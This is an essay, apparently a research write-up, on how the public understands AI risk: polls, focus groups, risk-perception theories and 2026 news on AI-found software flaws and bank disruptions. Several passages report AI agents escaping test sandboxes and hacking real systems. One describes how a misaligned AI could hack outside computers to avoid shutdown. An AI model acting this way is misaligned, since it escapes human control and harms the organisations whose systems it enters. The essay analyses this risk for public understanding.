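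For the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face breach. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. They compared it to films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*.

The people in Engagious's summary talked about science fiction when they heard about a real AI system that escaped and hacked a company. The summary does not mention anyone who feared for their own bank account. If people automatically turned reports of AI risk into personal worries, a story about hacking should easily have produced such fears. But their absence is weak evidence, because the summary is short and the firm was looking for persuasive messages, so it may have left out reactions that didn't serve this purpose.

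The script also influenced what people said. It acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood, and Engagious thinks this may be why participants brought up so many films. That can't be the whole reason people make the comparison, since Civiqs' respondents mentioned *The Terminator* without that hint. The script had also covered jobs, harm to children and privacy before it came to Hugging Face, so if a participant had then worried about work, nobody could have known whether the escape story was the cause. It would be a cleaner test to tell participants the story first and ask them straight away what it meant to them.

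Participants sometimes accepted that AI could do harm but thought it would happen to somebody else, which is the opposite of translating a risk into a personal worry. In the first round, the argument that AI makes people dumber did poorly because those who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they worried about its effect on children.

Concrete detail can make AI less alarming. When Slingshot asked about AI in war, respondents leaned against it, and one woman said that in Hollywood films "it never ends well". A later question described how the US military had used AI to process data and identify targets in Iran, and a plurality supported that use. Many distinguished between a tool that analyses information and a machine that makes decisions. The description also presented the system as fast and successful, which alone may explain the support.

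The public sometimes worries about loss of control directly, without turning it into something more familiar. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) collected the views of 330 Americans through an interactive website and compared them with interviews given by 100 prominent figures in AI. The public worried about AI getting out of control, while the prominent figures put more emphasis on regulation. The 330 Americans were representative of the country in age, sex, ethnicity and political leaning, so the fear is not confined to people who follow AI safety.

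Loss of control is less prominent in the metaphors people use for AI in general. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from the public and found that the most common were a tool such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%). Only about 1% compared AI to a god, and another 1% to a figure from folklore such as a fairy godmother. These metaphors show how people picture AI, not what they fear from it. People who think of AI as a tool may find it easier to imagine a criminal using it than AI acting on plans of its own, but the percentages don't show whether they reason this way.

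### AI researchers give similar answers

AI researchers talk about similar dangers to the public, so people who bring up scams and jobs don't necessarily misunderstand the technology. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people who had recently published papers on AI and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read 3,718 answers and assigned up to three themes to each by hand. Only 3% of answers were about existential risk. The most common themes were malicious use, incorrect or inappropriate use, misinformation and jobs.

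| Theme | Civiqs: US public | Anthropic: Claude users | O’Donovan and colleagues: AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and unreliability | 21%, including misinformation | 27% | 4% |
| Misinformation | Included above | 14% | 9% |
| Malicious use | 14% | 13%, including fraud | 11% |
| Fraud and impersonation | 8% | Included above | 1% |
| Jobs and the economy | 9% | 22% | 7% |
| Privacy | 7% | 13% | 4% |
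| Loss of control or extinction | 8% | 7% | 3%, plus 4% for alignment and control |

The percentages for Claude users tend to be higher because Anthropic counted every concern each person raised. The last row also depends on how researchers grouped concerns. Anthropic put extinction, misalignment and uncontrollable AI together, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues separated existential risk from alignment and control. Combining their two themes gives about 7% at most, close to the figures for Claude users and the American public. On this evidence, the public is no more likely than AI researchers to overlook the abstract danger.

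The 3% is a share of answers, not an estimate of the chance of extinction. A researcher may think AI could plausibly cause extinction and still worry more about people misusing it now. O'Donovan and colleagues call their result a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks. It corrects the impression that most AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction, but it does not show that the risk is small.

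The researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, two years before the Philadelphia tip and the Hugging Face breach, and their priorities may have changed since. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The survey included people who apply AI in other sciences and may have no special knowledge of misalignment.

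Among researchers who thought AGI was inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also more likely to mention privacy (5% compared with 2%). As in the Clearer Thinking study, concern about an abstract danger went together with concern about an ordinary one. These researchers are experts, so they seem unlikely to have confused the two.

Many researchers blamed people rather than machines. One was worried about what criminals, armies and greedy companies would do with much less capable systems, not about "super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself." Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. But Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes that few of these researchers described a specific case, and that it was often unclear whether they meant deliberate harm. A researcher who writes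 only "misuse" could mean fraud, or a doctor trusting a chatbot too much.

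## Why an unfamiliar danger is understood through a familiar one

Interviews and polls rarely show how a report about runaway AI leads someone to fear for their own bank account. Several psychological theories could explain this, but psychologists developed them to account for how people think about other subjects, such as causes of death or psychoanalysis, so applying them to AI risk stories is mostly inference.

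### Answering an easier question

Most people have no way to estimate how likely humanity is to lose control of AI. They can much more easily say whether they can picture being hacked. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2012, first printed in 2002), Kahneman and Frederick proposed that people often respond to a hard question by answering an easier one, a process they called attribute substitution.

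In the online text of a Nobel Prize lecture, Kahneman (2018) explains that when the quality someone has to judge doesn't come readily to mind but a related one does, the person judges the related quality without noticing the switch and gives the result on the scale they were asked to use. More deliberate thinking could catch the mistake but often doesn't. For example, people asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may go by how easily they can think of couples who broke up quickly. Judging frequency by how easily examples come to mind is the availability heuristic, which Tversky and Kahneman described in *Availability* (1973).

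There is good evidence that substitution happens. One experiment used a sketch of Tom W., an imaginary graduate student with a tidy mind and little interest in other people, which the psychologists had written to fit the less popular fields of study. One group ranked nine fields by how closely Tom resembled their typical student, another estimated how many students each field had, and a third ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The third group was told that the sketch came from unreliable tests, so they should have favoured the popular fields, but their ranking matched the ranking by resemblance almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97.

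In another experiment, students said how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but the correlation rose to 0.66 when the dating question came first, apparently because students used their feelings about dating to judge their lives. Similarly, if a pollster asks about hacking just before asking about loss of control, the two worries may be correlated only because of the order of the questions.

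But substitution does not fully explain why people turn reports of AI risk into worries about hacking. Someone who answers a question about loss of control by picturing a hacked account will give a distorted estimate but still think they have answered the original question, so they have no reason to start talking about hackers. The theory fits better if the question is "What worries you about AI?" and people name the first bad thing involving computers that comes to mind. That is plausible, but the experiments about Tom W. and the students' dates did not test it.

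### Cases among friends

Tversky and Kahneman noted that events that come easily to mind tend to be common, but that ease of recall also depends on other things. News coverage is probably one of them. In 1978 Lichtenstein and colleagues asked Americans to estimate the yearly deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimate quiet ones, such as diabetes, possibly because newspaper coverage is skewed in the same way. Homicide was 23% less common than suicide, but newspapers reported it 9.6 times as often. If this reasoning is right, heavy coverage of AI break-ins should make people think they are common.

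The evidence for this famous conclusion is weak. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the American data and two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. The media exaggerated dramatic dangers in all three countries, but people's estimates showed the same bias only in the original study. The combined data pointed to no such bias. People seemed to base their estimates on deaths among family, friends and acquaintances rather than deaths in the news.

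Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared possible influences on these judgments. They asked Swiss students how many people different causes of death kill, how much public money should go towards saving one person from each, and which of two causes carries the higher risk of dying. The number of cases that students could recall among people they knew predicted their answers best overall, while media reports had a negligible effect. Dread mattered more for the questions about money and risk than for the number of deaths.

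If people judge how common hacking is by the victims they know, someone with two friends who have been hacked will think it common, whatever the news says about AI. That would support the rival explanation that people were worried about hacking before they heard about AI risk. It would not explain why anyone rates extinction by AI as a high risk, since nobody knows a victim of it.

However, Lichtenstein and colleagues deliberately left out obscure and unfamiliar causes of death, and the later studies used much the same list. People with no cases of their own to draw on may rely more on news and films. The finding that media coverage has little influence may therefore not apply to misaligned AI, which is the kind of danger the list excluded.

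Some campaigners have built a strategy on availability. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI takeover is hard to relate to because it is unlike anything people have experienced, whereas a parent can easily imagine a chatbot harming their child. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise the public, while existential risk had the least. This fits the theory, but the test measured how well each message worked, not whether people reinterpreted one danger as another. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, either of which could have produced the same result.

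The 1983 film *The Day After* is a possible counterexample to the theory that people understand unfamiliar dangers through familiar ones, because it influenced public opinion about nuclear war even though no full nuclear war had ever happened. One reply is that viewers knew of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This may be true, but almost any danger resembles something people remember, so the theory needs a way to predict which resemblances will matter.

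### A new thing with an old name

In 1961 the psychologist Serge Moscovici published a study of how the French public had taken up ideas from psychoanalysis. His study became the basis for the theory of social representations, the shared ideas and images that help a group make sense of its world. According to the theory, people first fit a new thing into a category they already know, which Moscovici called anchoring. They also give it a concrete image, a process called objectification. Brondi et al. (2021) describe both processes as part of how the public copes with a new technology.

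In *Introductory Address*, Moscovici (1993) gives the example of AIDS, which people understood through the much older idea of contagion. In the same way, someone who hears that an AI agent has broken into a company might think of it as the work of hackers and imagine a man in a hood at a keyboard. They would then have a reason to worry about their passwords, even though no such man exists. Of all the theories, this one comes closest to describing translation, because it explains how the danger itself changes in a person's mind.

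Psychologists also use "anchoring" for a bias in judging numbers, which is unrelated to Moscovici's kind of anchoring, which involves categories. If a pollster asks whether the chance of extinction by AI is above or below 50%, and then asks for an exact figure, people tend to give a higher answer than if the pollster had started with 1%. Their estimate shifts without necessarily changing their idea of what AI is. Kahneman explicitly excludes this bias from attribute substitution, because the pollster's number is a possible answer to the original question and not to an easier one.

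People do use familiar categories to understand AI, but these are seldom criminal. Gerakopoulou and Christakis (2025), in *A structural approach of the AI social representations*, asked 249 media students in Greece to write down the first few words that "artificial intelligence" brought to mind. Technology and the future were central to their answers, and threats were more marginal. Gerakopoulou and Christakis conclude that the figure of the robot gives familiar human features to a technology that people otherwise find vague. *Discursively negotiating AI* found that members of online communities thought of chatbots as, among other things, a "creative partner". Engagious's focus groups understood the Hugging Face breach through films about rogue machines, which are familiar but also close to the real danger.

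Gerakopoulou and Christakis cite Crepel and Cardon, who analysed about 30,000 English-language press articles from 2015 to 2019. Crepel and Cardon found that the critical articles discussed AI in two separate ways. Some were about robots that escape control and threaten humanity, and others were about algorithms, with complaints of bias, surveillance and fraud. A reader familiar with both may think of films when hearing about an escaped agent, and of scams when hearing about a chatbot.

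The theory is hard to test because it rarely specifies which familiar category people will choose. *On Serge Moscovici's 95th anniversary* attributes some of the theory's popularity to its flexible assumptions, which researchers in many fields have been able to adapt. That flexibility also makes it easy to explain a fear afterwards. Listeners who worry about hackers can be said to have anchored AI to crime, and those who worry about robots to have anchored it to films. To be useful here, the theory would have to predict which category they will choose.

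### Dread and unfamiliarity

From the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues had people rate hazards on numerical scales, a method known as the psychometric approach. They found that two dimensions accounted for much of how people see risk: dread, which is higher for dangers that are catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, and unfamiliarity, or "unknown risk", which is higher for dangers that are new and hard to observe. According to *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015), the public and the media are very likely to discuss hazards that score high on both, while people often underestimate those that score low.

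Extinction by AI should score near the top on both dimensions, since it would kill everyone and has no precedent. Fraud probably scores low on both, because people know it well and usually survive it. Hacking is harder to place because it ranges from a stolen password, which is a familiar nuisance, to an AI system shutting down a hospital, which is unfamiliar and serious. Job loss is familiar and not usually fatal, though losing a job to a machine that can do everything may frighten people more than an ordinary redundancy. These placements are guesses based on the definitions.

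If they are right, people should find extinction more alarming than its probability alone would suggest. Pachur and colleagues recount a similar finding about nuclear power by Slovic and colleagues in 1979, in which people expected it to cause the fewest deaths but rated its risk the highest. The polls on AI only partly fit this pattern, because many Americans say they are concerned about extinction but judge it less of a risk than more ordinary dangers. Even when people do dread extinction, the dread gives them no reason to translate it into a familiar danger such as a hacked account, since they already have something to fear.

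Several studies have applied the psychometric approach to AI. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) studied the public, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared the public with academic AI experts, and *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024) compared Germany with China. But these studies focus on risk, benefit and overall value rather than Slovic's two dimensions, so they cannot confirm where AI dangers fall on either dimension.

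All three start from the observation that people who see a technology as useful tend to see it as less risky, a pattern common to many technologies. This would fit Anthropic's finding that daily users of AI worry less. One explanation is that people use their general feeling about a technology to judge everything else about it, which Slovic and colleagues call the affect heuristic. Kahneman thinks this idea is probably the most important recent development in research on mental shortcuts.

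The affect heuristic could connect an AI risk story to a fear of hacking even if people don't confuse the two. A frightening report makes people feel worse about AI, and they then judge all its dangers to be greater. This would explain why people in the Clearer Thinking survey who worried more about one AI danger also tended to worry more about others, but so would differences in how anxious people are generally.

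### Is loss of control too far away?

The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman proposed that people think about an event more abstractly when it seems further away. In *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (2010), an event is more distant if it is further away in time or space, involves people less like oneself, or is more hypothetical. A wedding a year from now might bring to mind love and commitment, while a wedding tomorrow brings to mind what to wear and how to get there.

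For many people, loss of control over AI is distant in time and likelihood, whereas someone could hack their account tonight. The theory would therefore predict vague thoughts about loss of control and detailed thoughts about hacking. It would not predict that people replace the first worry with the second unless we also assume that they find vague thoughts unsatisfying and look for something definite to fear.

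The theory is now in serious doubt. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of it by 78 laboratories on 11,775 people, with a separate experiment for each kind of distance. Participants imagined everyday actions as near or distant, then chose between a description of each action's purpose and a description of how to do it. For example, making a list could be "getting organized" or "writing things down".

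| Kind of distance | Earlier estimate | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | Not a direct replication | 0.03 |
| Social distance | Not a direct replication | −0.27 |

The figures are in standard deviations, and a positive number means that distance made people think more abstractly. The result for social distance was in the opposite direction to the one predicted, but it fell to almost zero after the researchers adjusted for the abstract descriptions sounding more positive. Only the result for time was distinguishable from zero in the predicted direction. An experiment would need about 4,900 participants to detect an effect this small reliably, and the typical earlier experiment had 70.

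Other checks have had similarly poor results. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat 20 randomly selected studies with larger samples, and 19 of the replications failed. Calderon and colleagues also cite Maier and colleagues' reanalysis of the earlier literature, which put the effect near zero after correcting for publication bias.

Defenders of the theory blame the way the 78 laboratories ran the experiments. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* criticises inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It reports a reanalysis and a new study that both found an effect of distance in time. Inattention can't be the whole problem, because Calderon and colleagues got similar results after removing people who failed a question about the instructions. The theory may still hold for distance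 in time, but it is too uncertain to support an explanation of how people understand AI.

Campaigners have similarly tried to make climate change feel closer, hoping that people would do more about it. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior* finds little evidence that this works on its own, and notes that much of the supporting evidence is correlational. People who feel close to climate change may act more because they already cared about it.

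### What happens to a story as people retell it

A person may also worry about hacking because the account of AI risk they heard was about hacking. Scientists, journalists, officials and friends all pass on information about a danger. Each chooses what to include and may make the danger sound greater or smaller. The public then reacts, for instance by avoiding a product or demanding a law, and that reaction can become news. In 1988 Roger Kasperson and colleagues called this whole process the social amplification of risk.

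A headline writer covering the false tip to the Philadelphia police would naturally emphasise the murder, and someone who saw only the headline might tell a colleague that AI is framing people. After enough retellings, a report that a model had found a weakness in one kind of encryption could become a claim that nobody's bank account is safe. In both of these invented cases, the story changed before it reached the last listener, who correctly understood what they were told.

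Hilliard and colleagues similarly argue that news outlets have exaggerated how close AGI is. They propose that media framing helps shape fear of AI, along with people's knowledge of the technology and how closely they encounter it. Their paper is conceptual, so it does not test how much the framing matters.

Pachur's results count against a simple version of amplification in which the public believes whatever the media emphasise. People may take into account where they got their examples. The results don't show whether friends have more influence, because people in the studies relied on deaths among people they knew, which is different from believing a friend's account of a news story.

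Amplification is also difficult to disprove in general, because the theory allows each person to strengthen or weaken the message. Researchers could test it on a particular story by giving people Anthropic's original report, having them describe it to others, and continuing through several retellings. If the report never mentioned hacking or fraud but later versions did, the researchers could see which retelling introduced it.

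### Telling the explanations apart

The theories imply different predictions about who will fear hacking after hearing about a runaway AI system. These predictions are inferences, since the theories were not developed with AI in mind.

| Explanation | When fear of hacking should rise |
|---|---|
| Availability | When the story brings to mind people the listener knows who were hacked |
| Anchoring in Moscovici's sense | When the listener thinks of the AI system as a kind of hacker |
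| Dread and affect | When the story is frightening, and other fears about AI should rise too |
| Psychological distance | When runaway AI seems too remote to picture, so the listener looks for something definite |
| Social amplification | When someone retelling the story has added hacking or played it up |

An experiment could test whether availability or Moscovici's anchoring is the better explanation. Researchers would first ask people whether anyone they know has been hacked. They would then wait several weeks, so that the question was no longer fresh in people's minds, and give everyone the same facts about an AI agent that ignored its instructions and copied itself to another server. Half would read that the agent acted "like a burglar", and half that it acted "like a runaway train". If the burglar version raised fear of hacking much more than the train version, whether or not people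 knew a victim, anchoring would be the better explanation. If the comparison made no difference but people who knew a victim became more afraid than those who didn't, the results would favour availability.

The method from the Tom W. experiment could separate the effects of availability and dread. One group would rank a list of AI dangers by how easily they could picture them, another by how much they dreaded them, and a third by how likely they thought each one was. If the likelihood ranking closely followed the ease ranking, people would probably be using availability, and if it followed the dread ranking, they would probably be going by their feelings. The list would need to include dangers that are dreadful but hard to picture, or the ease and dread rankings would be too similar to tell apart.

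### Perhaps people are right to think about hacking

A simpler view than any of these theories is that people understand a story about runaway AI well enough, but give their attention to harms they can do something about, such as hacked accounts. Someone who hears that an AI system has escaped its test environment can't recapture it, but they can use a stronger password, check their bank statement or learn a new skill.

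There is some evidence that attention to nearby harms is sensible. Pachur and colleagues found that the causes of death students had encountered among people they knew tended to be the more common ones, and that personal experience was a better guide to the number of deaths than dread. Moscovici objected more broadly to research that presents everyday thinking as a collection of errors. He argued that if ordinary reasoning were that bad, one would have to ask whether people were thinking at all.

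But personal experience helps people judge only harms that have already happened to somebody. Before an AI system causes its first catastrophe, nobody will know a victim of one, whether the chance of a catastrophe is tiny or large. People who rely on their own experience will therefore judge the danger of scams well but misjudge unprecedented dangers.

The simpler view also does not easily explain why job loss ranks near the top in most surveys, since a truck driver can do little to stop a company from buying self-driving trucks. And people can act on loss of control, at least as voters. The many Americans who want the government to prioritize human control of AI may understand the problem but see no way to deal with it themselves, in which case it would be reasonable to leave it to the government.

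Attribute substitution and the simpler view predict different reactions when someone points out the switch. According to Kahneman, people who notice that they have answered the wrong question change or abandon their answer. Suppose an interviewer tells a person who fears for their bank account that the story was about a machine nobody could stop, not about theft. If the person says, "Oh, then that's not what I meant," they had probably made a substitution. If they reply, "I know, but I can protect my account and I can't stop the machine," they may never have been confused. Because people can invent good reasons after the fact, the interviewer should ask them to retell the story in their own words before correcting them.

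## Hacking: from reports about AI models to worries about bank accounts

Of all the everyday fears about AI, hacking is the closest to what alignment researchers worry about. One way to break into a computer system is to find a flaw in its software and exploit it, for example to read files or run commands. An AI model that is good at this can do it for a criminal, and a misaligned agent might do it in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it. Job loss has no such link with misalignment, since a company can replace its accountants with a model that does exactly what it is told.

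Hacking also matters for loss of control. If its owners tried to shut it down, an AI system could keep running only on computers they did not control, and hacking is an obvious way to get access to such computers. Someone who hears about runaway AI and thinks of hackers is therefore partly right, but may be wrong about who the attacker would be and whose computers are at risk.

### How experts rate the danger

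Even experts find it hard to separate misuse from misalignment in hacking risks. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their ratings. The risk "weapons and cyberattacks" covered deliberate use of AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covered abilities such as hacking and deception, which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two risks overlap.

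The experts placed both risks among the five most severe. On average, they estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years without new safeguards. Even with practical safeguards, they put the chance above 10% for both risks. They also named finance as one of the most vulnerable sectors. These figures summarise opinions, not observed frequencies. The category "weapons and cyberattacks" includes bioweapons as well as hacking.

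The study also defined a catastrophe as something far larger than a hacked account, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. An attack on payment systems could cost that much without anyone's savings disappearing. By contrast, thieves who took $50,000 from each of a thousand households might ruin them all, but the $50 million total would count only as "substantial" harm, well below the top of the scale.

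### A warning to banks

In summer 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. On 3 August Crosman (2026) wrote in the trade publication American Banker, in *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks*, that agents had broken out of their sandboxes three times. A sandbox is a test environment that should keep a model away from real systems. Anthropic's alignment assessment, mentioned earlier, covers four cases.

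The models did enter real systems, which is serious. But "broke out" suggests they forced their way out of the sandbox, and they may not have had to, because somebody had connected the tests to the internet by mistake.

The lesson for banks was an inference, but a reasonable one, because banks run much of the same software as other companies and are adopting AI agents themselves. A bank's head of security who reads about the incidents and worries about the bank is worrying about the same kind of danger.

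A customer who worries about her savings is also assuming that an agent would get into her bank and then do something that cost her money. Unlike a thief, an agent that has strayed out of a test has no obvious use for her money. It might do damage by accident, for instance by deleting records or overloading a server, but she would then be more likely to lose access to her account than to lose the money in it.

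### Were the fears about Mythos overstated?

Governments had begun to worry about AI and banks some months earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread, and it invited selected companies to test their defences in a programme called Project Glasswing. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the risk. By early May the White House was considering rules on how companies release new models.

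Many security professionals thought this reaction was excessive. On 20 May Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) quoted several. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how it would work in practice. A researcher with early access said AI had already been finding more bugs than people could handle. The difficult part was checking which bugs were real, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything.

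Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that most attacks still did not rely on AI. Criminals could already carry out a ransomware attack in under an hour, locking up a victim's files and demanding payment.

This is a good argument that AI would add little to what the best criminals can do, but it is less reassuring about everyone else. The researcher with early access also said that Mythos needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, which makes hacking easier for people with less skill. At the time, the model needed so much computing power that few could run it, but Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected somebody to solve that problem quickly.

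Google had already announced on 11 May that it had caught a major crime group using AI to find a previously unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. Google described the case as the first of its kind.

Reuters also noted that the way Anthropic presented Mythos had increased both the perceived threat and the company's standing. A company that sells AI models benefits when people believe its models are powerful, which is a reason to look for other evidence, though the warning could still be true. The practitioners' claim was also limited, since they doubted only that access to such a model would immediately make new kinds of attack possible, and they were speaking just a month after its release.

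### Attacks since May

Later evidence has made the practitioners' view harder to defend. In *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work*, Holmes reports for the technology publication The Information that hackers used the AI models Claude and Grok to automate attacks on banks. After the Mythos announcement, security professionals had said that hackers would eventually use similar models in this way, and Holmes concludes that they now have. This was misuse, because people directed the models to attack the banks. The report is good evidence that AI now helps people attack banks, but such attacks do not necessarily take money from customers.

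In November researchers at Calif, a security firm, announced a serious flaw in Java, one of the world's most widely used programming languages. The flaw, which they called Java4Shell, could let an attacker take control of a server without a password. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* that one researcher found it with the help of AI in an hour and developed a working attack in two more hours. The AI cost less than $200 to run. Calif estimated that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use Java. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to install a fix immediately.

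The reports of the flaw are well supported. Oracle credited Calif with the discovery and released a fix on 17 November, the same day Calif published its findings, and several other companies confirmed them. The flaw's severity is less clear. Otto (2026) reports in *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* that Calif gave it 9.2 out of 10 on a standard severity scale, on which anything above 9 counts as critical. Oracle gave it 8.1. Calif also said that no single method of attack would work on every target, because each requires its own steps.

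Two days later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories* that hackers were trying to exploit Java4Shell, but that nobody had confirmed a successful attempt.

Both sides of the argument about Mythos can find support in this case. AI made it very cheap, at least for an experienced researcher, to find a flaw in software that much of the economy uses. But the people who found it were on the defenders' side, and they held back the details of attacks on particular products to give users time to update. Thousands of organisations still had to find and fix every affected program, the work that the practitioners had called the real problem in May.

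Reuters' *Governments warn Java flaw leaves computer systems open to hackers* (2026) reports that AI may have cut the time available to fix flaws from days to hours or minutes. Only a month earlier, Calif had found a flaw in another programming language, PHP, and governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline as a precaution. When a friendly researcher discloses a flaw, the disclosure can make everyone safer in the long run, but it puts those who are slow to install the fix in more danger.

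### Blaming AI for a broken bank app

In the week before Calif's announcement, Microsoft's email service failed, the US aviation authority grounded flights across the country and customers of several large banks had trouble with their accounts. Outages at Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) followed. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, writes that people online immediately blamed AI agents. These people seem to have gone from a broken bank app to an AI doomsday, which is the reverse of translating runaway AI into a worry about their bank account.

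The evidence does not support these worries. Experts told Walker that the disruptions did not appear to involve hacking. Chase, the bank, blamed an internal software bug. Microsoft blamed an old bug, heavy traffic and reduced server capacity, and the aviation authority said that a flood of network traffic had destabilised ageing equipment. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services, received nearly 6 million complaints from the United States in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. However, there had been three major outages in the previous 30 days, fewer than the typical five.

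Another explanation was that companies had broken their own systems in the rush to fix Java. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery*, wrote that this rush led to widespread outages. The dates don't fit, at least for the banks, because Tangermann's *Wait, Why Did Every Major Bank Just Go Down?* (2026) reported the bank outages on 16 November, a day before the public learned of the flaw. Some companies might have had advance notice, but Reuters reported on 18 November that neither the authorities nor the companies had linked the disruptions to Java.

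An indirect connection with AI is more plausible. Because AI can find weaknesses so quickly, organisations are updating their software faster, and hurried updates can go wrong. Karolis Kaciulis, an engineer at Surfshark, told Reuters that so much patching "makes systems less stable". Apple blamed an internal update for its outage. Walker says that patching explains most cases, although the statements from Chase, Microsoft and the aviation authority don't mention it.

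Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, doubted even this connection. She compared the outages to a broken traffic light that gridlocks the surrounding streets, and said such failures had been happening for decades. If Kaciulis is right, though, AI could prevent a customer from paying a bill without any hacking. A poll limited to hacking would miss that harm.

### The attack on Ghana's banks

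In Ghana, an attack more clearly harmed bank customers. On 29 November the country's central bank confirmed cyberattacks on parts of the financial system. *Ghana warns of cyberattacks on financial system amid banking disruptions* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attacks affected dozens of banks and that some outages lasted a week. Banks took some of their apps and internet services offline and lowered the daily limits on accounts and mobile money wallets.

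The central bank said there was no sign of a threat to customers' deposits. It did not answer Greig's question about whether attackers had stolen any funds, but an official later repeated that deposits were safe. According to The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana prioritizes containing AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), the central bank also insisted that financial institutions must bear all operational losses. On this account, customers temporarily lost access to their money but did not lose any of it.

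AI's role in the attack is less certain than the attack itself. Greig does not attribute the attack to AI. The New Statesman's *Bank of Ghana warns of AI agent swarm cyberattacks on banking services* (2026) reports that the central bank blamed "agent swarms", groups of AI agents that divide up the work of a break-in. The central bank is in a good position to know, but it also regulates the banks that failed. A government task force formed on 30 November was still due to report.

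Even if the central bank is right, the phrase "agent swarm" could mislead people by suggesting that the agents act by themselves. Somebody presumably chose to attack Ghana's banks and launched the agents. The number of attempts can also mislead. Some institutions reported more than 200,000 attempts to enter their systems in a day, but attempts can fail, and automated tools can make many of them on one target.

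### How a mathematical result became a rumour about banks

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. RSA, a widely used method, relies on two prime numbers being easy to multiply but hard to recover from the result. Most people could work out 53 × 61 on paper but would need much longer to find the two primes that multiply to give 3,233. In RSA-2048, the number has 617 digits, and no known method can factor it in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. If an AI lab had found a fast way to factor such numbers, anyone who had it could attack systems from web browsers to banking apps.

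In the second half of November, people on social media claimed that this had happened. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumours had been building for two weeks by the end of the month. The rumours had some basis, because Anthropic had shown new results about encryption to a panel of cryptographers before publication, but those results did not concern RSA.

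Over the last weekend of November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to a web page where the panel would publish a statement (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The page had no statement yet, so readers knew only that experts had something to announce and had to guess what it was. The link came from an employee of an AI lab, which probably made the existing rumour seem more credible.

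Elon Musk then wrote that he had heard "from a few people" that an AI lab might have cracked RSA-2048. His post linked a famous name to the rumour and helped spread its most specific and alarming version. He offered no evidence and did not name his sources, who could have been repeating the same posts everyone else had seen.

The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi was more careful, posting that he had seen a "very significant" result but that it was not about RSA. Anyone who repeated only the first half would have quoted him accurately but made the rumour worse.

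On the morning of 30 November, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security said its experts were "intensively reviewing" claims that someone had broken RSA-2048. A security agency would have good reason to review such claims even if it thought they were probably false. In Tangermann's headline, however, the agency "warns RSA may have been cracked". The article described the review correctly, but people who saw only the headline would have thought a government had found evidence.

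The engineer at an AI company, the famous businessman and the national agency did not provide three separate reasons to believe the rumour, though a reader could by this point have counted them that way. Weis had said nothing about RSA, Musk was passing on hearsay, and the agency was checking a claim already in circulation. The theory of social amplification describes this kind of retelling, and here the documents show much of what changed at each step.

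Later the same day the reports became more accurate. Reuters learned from anonymous sources that Anthropic's announcement would concern post-quantum encryption, newer methods that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. These computers use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary ones, but nobody has yet built one that could break the encryption in use today. In a second article, Tangermann cited a Wired report that the announcement had nothing to do with RSA, and told readers it was not the time to panic.

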